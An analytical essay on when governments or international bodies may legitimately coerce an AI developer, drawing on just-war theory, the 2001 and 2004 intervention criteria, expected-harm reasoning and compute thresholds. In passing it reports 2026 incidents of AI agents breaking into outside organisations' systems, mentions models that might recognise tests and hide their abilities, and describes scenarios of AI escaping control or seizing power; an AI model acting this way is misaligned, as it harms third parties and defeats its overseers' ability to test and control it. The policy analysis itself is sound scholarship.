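# When outside coercion of an AI developer is legitimate: the proposed tests and their problems

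## What counts as outside coercion, and where the tests come from

Coercive intervention against an AI developer means that an outside actor uses binding orders, penalties, seizure, sabotage or armed force to make the developer do something or stop doing something. In the typical case, a company is training an AI system that may endanger people everywhere, including in countries with no authority over the company, and it does not intend to stop. A government, a group of governments or an international body considers stopping the company, by law within its jurisdiction and by armed force outside it. The question is when that actor, the intervener, would have the moral right to do so.

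Most of the proposed tests predate the AI industry. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats developed them for wars, and later for armed interventions to rescue people from massacre. Under these tests, coercion is legitimate only if the harm is grave and likely, intervening would reduce it, milder measures would fail, and the force is proportionate. Some tests also consider whether the people affected consent, and whether the intervener has proper authority and is accountable for its mistakes.

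### The range of measures

A binding request for information is the mildest measure because it compels only disclosure. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

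The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum is higher for systems that the EU bans outright. Breaching a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

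An order to withdraw a model goes further. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American developer OpenAI, the European Commission's spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the most severe measure in the AI Act. But a European recall only governs what a company may offer in Europe, so a company that trains its models elsewhere can lose that market and continue training.

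A state can use export controls to stop advanced chips from leaving for the developer's country, or sanctions to freeze the foreign assets of the company or its leaders, or to stop trade with the country altogether. In the most serious cases, the intervener physically halts the work by seizing the chips, sabotaging the data centre with a cyberattack or bombing it. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft treaty that calls seizure, sabotage and attacks of this kind "Protective Actions".

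*The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) offers a principle for choosing within this range. It is the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a body of twelve that the Canadian government and several foundations set up in 2000 to work out when states may intervene to protect people in other states. The commission held that interveners should always consider less coercive measures before more coercive ones, and that the bar can be lower for political, economic and judicial measures than for military action. But this order is only a rough guide to the damage the measures do. The commission noted that blanket economic sanctions had become discredited because the hardship they caused civilians was out of all proportion to their likely effect on leaders' behaviour. A cyberattack that disabled one data centre might well hurt fewer people than an embargo on a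 whole country.

### Three kinds of intervener

A host state is a state where the developer or its computing facilities are located. If a company has its offices in one country and its data centres in another, both are host states. Under a host state's ordinary law, regulators can issue orders, police can seize chips with a warrant, and the company can appeal to the courts. A host state doesn't need another state's permission to act, but it may have reasons to leave the company alone, such as tax revenue or military advantage.

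A foreign state controls its own market and exports. The EU, a union of states, is in this position towards American developers. To do more than withhold trade, a foreign state has to act on the host state's territory or through the host's networks, and without the host's agreement that means sabotage or force.

An international body acts for many states at once. The main existing example is the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and military action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter when it finds a threat to international peace and security. The United States and China, where the best-known AI developers are based, both hold a veto there.

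### Coercion and the rule of non-intervention

Coercion works in two ways. In the extortion model, the intervener demands something and threatens harm if the target refuses, such as a fine unless a developer withdraws an AI system. The target still chooses, but under pressure, and it must know about the demand. The threat is coercive even if the intervener is bluffing or the target holds out. In the control model, the intervener takes away the target's ability to carry out its own choice, as when a cyberattack corrupts a training run. The intervener need not demand anything, and the target may never learn that anyone has acted. Persuasion without a threat of harm fits neither model, so a government that persuades a company to pause voluntarily has not coerced it.

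Both models describe pressure by one state on another, so they apply to a company only by analogy. They can still distinguish measures that look the same. A ban on chip exports is extortion if the exporting state offers to lift it once the developer's country regulates the developer, but it is closer to control if the state only wants to stop the chips from arriving.

Under international law, the customary rule of non-intervention bars states from coercing one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken this rule by funding, arming and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court did not count a trade embargo, a cut in a sugar quota or the suspension of aid as breaches, and it did not define coercion. States still disagree about economic pressure. Export controls on chips therefore fall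 in a disputed area, but a military strike on a data centre clearly does not, because it is also a use of force on another state's territory.

The rule protects only states. It does not cover pressure on a foreign company unless the intervener is using the company to coerce its government. It also does not cover matters on which a state has already bound itself. A country that has accepted no international limit on AI training is free to allow it, and a foreign government that coerces the country on this point commits a prohibited intervention. If the country had promised by treaty to prevent such training, it could not invoke the rule against governments that coerced it into complying, though it might still complain that they had violated its territory or a trade agreement.

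Within its scope, the rule against intervention is categorical. The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 forbids intervention "for any reason whatever". The rule does not provide for weighing the harm an intervention would prevent, so it is of little use for telling justified interventions from unjustified ones.

### Legitimacy, legality and acceptance

Legitimacy here means the moral right to coerce. It differs from legality, which is permission under the law, and from public acceptance, which is people's belief that the intervener is entitled to act.

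NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 shows how far legality and moral justification can diverge. The alliance acted without approval from the Security Council, whose members were divided. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty considered the legal justification "asserted but largely unargued" and the moral justification, on its face, much stronger. Critics challenged the moral case too, alleging that the intervention caused more carnage than it averted. Similarly, a strike on an AI data centre might be unlawful but save a great many lives. A host state's order to close an AI company might be lawful and popular, yet wrong because officials issued it to punish a political opponent.

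The commissioners did not want to rest their work on this distinction. In a NATO (2002) article, one of them dismissed talk of hard choices between the "legal" and the "legitimate" as a familiar but unhelpful academic refrain, and explained that the commission had recast the "right to intervene" as a "responsibility to protect". The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which reported to the United Nations in 2004, kept legality and legitimacy apart. It proposed guidelines for deciding whether the Security Council, once it has the legal power to use force, should do so as a matter of conscience and good sense. But the panel also spoke of the "common perception" that the Council's decisions rest on solid evidence and right reasons. An intervener can have good grounds without being believed to have them, and can also be believed to have them when it does not.

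### Just war theory and the lists of 2001 and 2004

The tests come from just war theory, which addresses when war is morally permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Its conditions for going to war are just cause, right intention, right authority, likelihood of success, last resort and proportionality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, defenders of intervention extend these conditions to the rescue of foreigners by analogy with individuals. They argue that a state, like a person, may use proportionate force to defend strangers against an imminent and unavoidable attack. The jurist Hugo Grotius had already devoted a chapter to war on behalf of others in the seventeenth century.

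Two international bodies turned this tradition into short lists of criteria. The 2001 commission was answering UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had asked how the world should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Annan set up the 2004 panel in September 2003. In *When is it right to fight*, a member of the panel recalls Annan's warning at the time that states claiming a right to act unilaterally, without waiting for the Security Council, were challenging the principles on which world peace had rested since 1945. The Japan Times' *intervention based on rules* (2005) traces the panel's five criteria to the commission's six.

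The commission and the panel wrote both lists for military force, without AI in mind. The lists correspond to the tests for coercing an AI developer as follows.

| Test for coercing an AI developer | International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, 2001 | United Nations panel, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and likely harm | Just cause: large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminently likely | Seriousness of threat: harm clear and serious enough to justify force on its face |
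| Evidence that intervening would help | Reasonable prospects: a reasonable chance of success, and consequences probably no worse than those of inaction | Balance of consequences: the same requirement |
| Last resort | Last resort: reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would fail | Last resort: the same requirement |
| Proper purpose | Right intention: the primary purpose is to halt or avert human suffering | Proper purpose: the primary purpose is to halt or avert the threat |
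| Proportionate means | Proportional means: the minimum scale, duration and intensity necessary | Proportional means: the same requirement |
| Consent of the people affected | No separate criterion; their support helps to show right intention | No criterion |
| Proper authority | Right authority: the Security Council before any other body | No criterion; the panel addressed its list to the Security Council |

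On both lists, "proportional means" chiefly limits force to the least that will do the job. Reasonable prospects and the balance of consequences cover whether even that minimum would do more harm than it prevents. The commission concluded that weighing these harms would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, or any other major power, because a larger war would be so difficult to avoid. If that is right, a strike on a developer in the United States or China would fail the test however dangerous the project, although the commission thought that sanctions and other pressure could still be considered.

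Consent has a minor place on the 2001 list and none on the 2004 list. Philosophers have since given it more attention. Parry's 2025 textbook, *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention*, devotes a chapter to it. Neither list requires interveners to answer for their mistakes. The commission comes closest with a separate responsibility to help rebuild a country after military intervention.

### Two differences from the AI case

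The target in the AI case is usually a private firm, whereas humanitarian intervention presupposes a government that shares the blame for its people's suffering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scale of culpability that runs from governments that commit atrocities to failed states that cannot prevent them. A country with working institutions that has only allowed a company to train models may not fit anywhere on that scale.

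This affects what an outsider may do about the harm more than it affects how grave the harm is. The commission saw no basic moral difference between state and non-state actors when judging whether people were in enough danger. But a functioning host state can restrain the company, so a foreign government can take the milder step of pressing the host to act. A foreign government that attacks the company's buildings also attacks the host state's territory and endangers people who had no part in the project.

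Humanitarian intervention protects people in other countries, whereas a dangerous AI system could also threaten the intervener's own citizens. The intervener could then claim self-defence, which the International Crisis Group treats as conceptually and practically distinct from intervention to protect other peoples, though both raise common questions about the precautions that should govern any military action. An attack on an AI project could have both justifications, and a government might switch between them when convenient.

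The second difference is that the harm is usually a forecast. The commission allowed force before large-scale killing had begun if there was clear evidence that it was likely, because otherwise states would have to wait for a genocide to start. It expected that evidence to come from UN agencies, humanitarian organisations and fact-finding missions, which can interview refugees and observe militias. There may be nothing comparable to observe before an AI disaster. The evidence is mostly tests on models and expert judgement about future systems, and the developer holds much of it. This is one reason why binding information requests are more important than they may seem, even though they are a mild form of coercion.

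Each list only partly fits this situation. The commission did not require intent to kill and counted natural catastrophes as possible grounds for intervention, so an accident with an AI system could qualify, but only if the harm were occurring or imminent. The United Nations panel accepted that the Security Council could act preventively against a threat that is not yet imminent, including one from non-state actors whom a state harbours or supports. In such cases, however, it wanted credible evidence of both capability and specific intent, and a developer that loses control of its own system may have intended no harm.

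## How grave and how likely the harm must be

A government that wants to stop a developer before any harm has happened has to show that the harm it expects is bad enough and likely enough to justify acting now. That judgement has four parts: how many people would suffer and how badly (severity), how likely the harm is (probability), how soon it would happen (imminence), and whether people could recover from it (reversibility).

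Leaving severity, probability, imminence or reversibility out of a test changes what it permits. Without severity, a government could use force to prevent a near-certain but minor harm, such as a leak of customers' addresses. Without probability, any catastrophe that someone can describe would justify force. Without imminence, a government could bomb a laboratory over a system that nobody expects to be finished for thirty years. Reversibility determines whether a government can safely wait for the first bad results before acting, because if people cannot recover from the harm, that evidence may come too late to use.

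### Expected deaths

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree, but Häggström grants that nobody can reduce risk to zero. He would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is therefore above 10⁻³⁰, but it is hard to say how far above.

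One way to answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Häggström does this for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release when he wrote in August 2025. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, then:

10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

That is a very large expected loss for a single product. Häggström takes the figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Pascal's wager has the same structure, in that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven is supposed to make it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is valid. Häggström therefore declines to conclude on this ground alone that a one-in-a-million risk is forbidden, or to say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

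The problem gets worse if the calculation includes people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which turns 8,000 expected deaths into 10 billion. His much larger estimates assume that humans settle other galaxies or live on as software. Under some of these, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths, so nobody could justify even crossing a street. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people, but he now considers it an impractical detour when everyone alive is at risk.

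An intervener also has reason to be cautious about relying on expected deaths alone. By that measure, a strike that killed 500 people at a data centre and removed a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction would save a net 7,500 lives, assuming a world population of 8 billion. A hostile government could claim that almost any large AI laboratory poses a risk of that size, and no one could disprove the claim.

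The calculation also leaves out whether the harm is reversible. A disaster certain to kill 8,000 people has the same expected death toll as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but humanity would recover only from the disaster.

### The Faust parameter, and why a limit per release fails

Another approach is to set a maximum probability directly. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He called this number the Faust parameter and put his own at 2%. Häggström reports that Aaronson argued humanity faces many other dangers, and that the hope of AI saving people from them justifies a 2% risk. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be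 a double-digit percentage.

Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole. A regulator would be wrong to apply it to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. This is about 82% after 10 releases and falls below half, to about 49%, after 35. Several companies each release new models every year, so together they could reach 35 quite soon. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, a regulator would have to hold each one to about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

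The formula assumes that each model's risk is independent of the others'. If all the models are safe or unsafe for the same reason, the total risk is lower than the formula gives, and each uneventful release is some evidence that the next will be uneventful too. That evidence is weaker when the next model is much more capable than earlier ones.

A limit on total risk avoids the arithmetic problem but creates a practical one. A company's safety assessment doesn't cover the risk from its competitors, so an outside body would have to track the total. The release that exceeds the limit may also be no more dangerous than the ones before it, and its developer could fairly ask why a government had singled it out.

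### What experts estimate, and why sceptics object

Applying any limit requires an estimate of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. Scher and colleagues are the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft treaty, and they want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In the same year Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong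 on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

But these estimates do not all measure the same thing. The survey figure assumes that AI first overtakes people at every task, so anyone who doubts that this will happen should lower it. "Catastrophic" also need not mean that everyone dies, so it would be wrong to multiply Bengio's or Amodei's number by 8 billion to estimate expected deaths. All of the estimates are judgements, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as there is for car crashes.

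Sceptics argue from this lack of evidence. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI is certain to bring substantial benefits and there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned in 2019 that exaggerated fears would produce needless barriers to useful technology. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California's legislature in 2024 that scenarios of machines running amok had "no basis in reality". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes all three to answer them.

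The industry group's claim is now the weakest, because in 2026 developers' own agents broke into other organisations' systems. McGinnis's argument is harder to dismiss. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it also causes deaths, and an intervener has to count them. But his advice to wait only works if regulators can learn what they need to know before the damage is done. For irreversible harm, he would have to explain what would warn them in time.

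Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström holds that developers should demonstrate before release that the risk is small, and that they have failed to do so. Under that rule, doubt about the risk is a reason to stop the developer, whereas if the intervener has to prove the danger, the same doubt is a reason not to intervene. A licensing authority can reasonably ask a company to show that its product is safe, as drug regulators do. It is much harder to defend a foreign government that bombs a building because the people inside could not prove that their work was safe.

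### Imminence or certainty

The older rules for using force before an attack put the burden on the intervener. Suppose a training run will last six months, and a foreign government asks a range of experts how likely the resulting system is to kill everyone. One third say 10%, one third say 1%, and one third say practically zero. The average is 3.7%, which amounts to almost 300 million expected deaths and exceeds Aaronson's 2% limit, but the median is only 1%. So the government can put the risk above or below the limit by choosing how to combine the estimates.

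The classic legal standard dates from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The case resembles outside coercion of an AI developer because the target was private property in a country with which Britain was at peace.

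The training run clearly fails this standard. The government has months to deliberate and can try many other means first, beginning with a request to the host state. But the standard works only if a defender who sees an attack coming can still stop it. If an AI system had copied itself to computers around the world, the threat might become instant and overwhelming only after it was too late to contain the system.

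Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats imminence as a useful rule of thumb for something more basic, which is how much the attacker knows. People who wait usually learn more and correct their mistakes, so the further off a threat is, the stronger the evidence must be to justify acting on it now. If a state somehow knew with complete certainty that an enemy would attack in two years, and that waiting would cost more lives, Dipert thinks it could strike at once. He gives a rough formula for how justified a war is:

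*J* ∝ *P* × *H* × *W*

Here *P* is the probability of the enemy's attack, *H* the harm it would do, and *W* the danger in waiting. The test resembles Häggström's calculation of expected harm, *P* × *H*, with *W* as an extra factor, but Dipert also requires each factor to pass its own minimum. A very large *H* therefore cannot make up for a tiny *P*, which blocks the Pascalian reasoning that troubled Häggström.

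Dipert requires the attacker to have evidence that makes the threat "all but certain", and a threat that is only "somewhat likely" never suffices. The attacker also needs good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right before. If the attacker fails to persuade numerous like-minded states, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, Dipert counts that as strong evidence that its case is not good enough.

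Dipert also tries to quantify the standard. In computer simulations of a repeated conflict between two players, some strategies attacked first when the opponent was about to attack, but sometimes did so by mistake. Total destruction rose once mistaken attacks went much above 10%, so Dipert concludes that roughly 90% accuracy is required. He acknowledges that the figure was highly sensitive to the payoffs he assumed. The simulated players also survive to play again, so the figure is a doubtful guide to extinction or to a nuclear war started by mistake.

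The disputed training run fails Dipert's test. A 3.7% average is nowhere near "all but certain", and two thirds of the experts are not persuaded that the risk is above 1%. The forecasters also cannot show a good record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Dipert does let the minimum for *P* fall somewhat as *H* grows. If it stayed fixed, even a 50% chance of extinction would fail the test, which would be an odd result. But he does not say how far the minimum can fall, and for AI that is the most important number to know.

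Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, goes further and drops the imminence requirement. He compares two cases in which a state can repel an attack only by striking immediately. The first has a 5% chance of an attack in three days, and the second a 95% chance of an attack in ten years. A rule based on imminence would allow force in the first case and forbid it in the second. Vergara thinks most people's intuitions favor the opposite. He concludes that the justification depends on the certainty of the wrong, and that people have mistaken nearness for certainty because the two usually go together. He leaves open how certain the wrong must be.

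For the training run, certainty and imminence both rule out force. But if nearly all the experts came to agree that a system planned for ten years' time had a 95% chance of killing everyone, and that no later action could stop it, Vergara's test would permit a strike that the *Caroline* standard would forbid. His answer seems right for that case, but it is a contrived one. Over ten years companies fail, governments change and researchers find solutions, so a forecast of 95% should itself be doubted. Requiring imminence protects against interveners who are too confident in their forecasts.

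Vergara's test has a different weakness in that it doesn't account for severity. Both of his cases involve the same kind of attack. A 5% chance of a border raid and a 5% chance of human extinction are equally uncertain, so his test would treat them alike.

Vergara's own comparison with drunk driving suggests how to deal with this. He argues that starting a war over an unlikely threat is wrong because, like drunk driving, it exposes other people to a serious risk, even if it happens to hurt nobody. The developer's training run could also expose people to such a risk. Police stop drunk drivers even though most of them would have got home safely, because pulling over a car does little damage, but they may not shoot at the car on the same evidence. Likewise, a 3.7% average could justify an order to disclose test results or to pause a training run while inspectors examine it, although it falls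 far short of what any of these standards would require for a military strike.

### Whether the right to life already obliges states to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international human rights law already requires states to regulate catastrophic AI risk, for instance by licensing and supervising AI developers. They reason that treaties and customary law oblige every state to protect life, which includes taking steps against threats from private companies, and that a state can also be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. In their view, the threat need not be imminent, since the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*. The threat also need not be certain, because the precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious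 or irreversible damage.

The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle from the environment to AI. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues infer that it applies to any grave but uncertain threat to life, though they cite serious disagreement in their footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule even for the environment.

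The European cases that Druzin and colleagues cite give their argument only limited support. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to guard against dangers that had not yet materialised, such as those from a rubbish tip or a reservoir close to people's homes. But everyone knew that rubbish tips can explode and dams can burst, whereas scientists disagree, as Druzin and colleagues accept, about whether AI poses an existential threat at all. In cases about police protection for individuals, the court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The risk from a disputed training run would probably not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues consider the test too narrow for threats to society at large. That is a reasonable view of what the law should be, but courts have yet to apply it to AI.

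They also raise the possibility that the law could require developers to prove their products safe, since developers hold most of the information, but they concede that this reading lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in a dispute over pulp mills.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it gives host states a duty to regulate, with some freedom to choose how, but gives other states no right to attack. Like a treaty promise, though, such a duty would stop the host state from invoking the rule of non-intervention against milder pressure to comply. Precaution also applies to the intervener, since a strike on another country's data centre could start a war, and that damage is hard to reverse too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle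 forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because all carry risks. He accepts a narrower version for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and Druzin and colleagues rely on that version.

### Thresholds already written down

Legislators have avoided much of this dispute by writing numerical thresholds into law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths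 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had set the threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage.

These figures are tiny compared with 8 billion deaths, but the laws authorise little coercion. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and fines those that don't comply. Fifty deaths is a sensible threshold for requiring a report, but it would be much too low for allowing an air strike.

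The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's significant impact on the European market, whether because of its reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. To decide which models to examine, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one step of arithmetic. An American executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers had to report to the government.

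MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies much more on computation. It would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both available in 2025, took roughly four and five times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

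The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build ASI, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The intervener then has to show only that someone broke the limit. It does not have to estimate a probability or show intent, which the 2004 United Nations panel wanted for preventive action. States could agree to such a presumption among themselves, much as they agree to inspections, but it is harder to see why it should bind a country that never signed.

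Those who favour limits on training compute also disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that specify a limit, and their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run could use a hundred times the compute allowed by the strictest proposal and still be legal under the most permissive.

### What a compute limit misses

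*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute limits as a practical substitute for measuring danger. Computation is easy to quantify, and a regulator can apply the limit before training begins. Tests of what a model can do come later and miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Häggström adds that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

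Computation becomes a less accurate substitute for capability every year. According to Scher and colleagues, improved methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below even the treaty's monitoring limit. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

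Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one covers this, and concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check them. A developer might evade a threshold by splitting its training across several locations, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

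A compute limit can also catch a large model that is harmless. This hardly matters if crossing the limit leads to an inspection, which can establish whether the model is dangerous. If crossing it leads directly to sabotage or attack, nobody checks the model for danger until afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds necessarily centre on what regulators can measure, even where that does not capture the whole risk.

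### What the incidents of 2026 would count as

In 2026, AI agents belonging to leading American developers broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, in several cases while the developers were testing the agents. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries. The written thresholds would lead to very different judgments about these intrusions.

| Threshold | Where the line is | The 2026 incidents |
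|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The conduct resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known harm is far below the line |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Below the line, and the Act takes effect only in January 2027 |
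| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the European market, including through harm to safety or public security; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Relevant evidence of systemic risk, with no minimum number of casualties |
| MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, prohibition above 10²⁴ | No effect on the result, which depends on the size of the training run |

California's definition concerns risk, so an incident can matter even when the damage is small. A developer whose agents have broken into one company has to consider whether they could do the same to a hospital or a power grid. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the models would almost certainly have been illegal however they behaved.

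None of the incidents comes close to the large-scale loss of life that the 2001 commission required for military intervention. They would not meet the *Caroline* standard either, because an intrusion that has ended is not an instant threat. Dipert argues, however, that even an actual armed attack justifies force only because it strongly suggests that more attacks will follow. The break-ins are likewise evidence about how probable a later catastrophe is. They show that agents can cause real harm outside the limits their developers set, and that developers' safeguards can fail. They are weaker evidence of whether a future system would try to seize power, or whether people could stop it.

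How far such incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Suppose they are five times as likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 36%, and someone who had put it at 0.1% should raise it to about 0.5%. The two would still be on opposite sides of Aaronson's 2%. A sceptic could also dispute the factor of five by arguing that an incident in a badly configured test is better evidence about the test than about the model. The developers' internal records would help to settle that dispute, and a government can demand them on much weaker evidence than it would need to justify an attack.

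## Evidence that intervening would reduce the harm

Even a grave and likely danger does not justify coercion that would do nothing to reduce it. The test of reasonable prospects, which is on both the 2001 and 2004 lists, rules out such coercion.

This test is counterfactual because it compares the world after an intervention with the world as it would have been without one, which nobody ever observes. If a government destroys the data centre where a company is training a dangerous system, and a competitor finishes a similar system six months later, the people the attack was supposed to protect are hardly any safer. An order that still leaves a 9% chance of catastrophe has helped if the chance would otherwise have been 10%.

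### A condition for lowering the total risk

A simple version of the comparison needs four quantities:

- *r* is the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes.
- *r′* is the chance of catastrophe after a successful stop, if rivals continue as they choose.
- *s* is the chance that the stop succeeds.
- *e* is the chance that the intervention escalates into an equally grave disaster, such as a nuclear war.

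If a failed attempt leaves the risk at *r*, the total risk after intervening is approximately:

*s* × *r′* + (1 − *s*) × *r* + *e*

This is lower than *r* only if:

*s*(*r* − *r′*) > *e*

The left-hand side is the expected gain from stopping the developer, and the right-hand side is the risk that the intervener creates. The condition is approximate because it double-counts cases in which both disasters would have happened, but the error is small at low probabilities. With *r* at 10% and *e* at 1.5%, the exact calculation requires a gain of about 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.5.

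The numbers in the following table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Rivals continue | Rivals are also bound |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without intervention (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after a successful stop (*r′*) | 8% | 2% |
| Chance that the stop succeeds (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain, *s*(*r* − *r′*) | 1 point | 4 points |
| Risk of escalation (*e*) | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Total risk after intervening | about 10.5% | about 7.5% |

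If rivals continue, the intervention makes the world slightly more dangerous. A better plan of attack would not help much, because the chance of success, *s*, would have to exceed 75% before the gain outweighed the risk of escalation. If rivals are also bound, a 19% chance of success would be enough. In this example, an intervener would do better to work on restraining the rivals than on improving the attack.

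*r′* can even be higher than *r*. A government that stops the most careful developer may leave a careless one in the lead, and then the intervention does harm even if nobody retaliates. For a court order against a company in the government's own territory, *e* is close to zero, so the order can pass the test with a much smaller gain than a missile strike would need.

### What rivals do when one developer stops

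Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say it is unclear how long any developer would need to get from the current frontier to ASI.

More recent evidence shows a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

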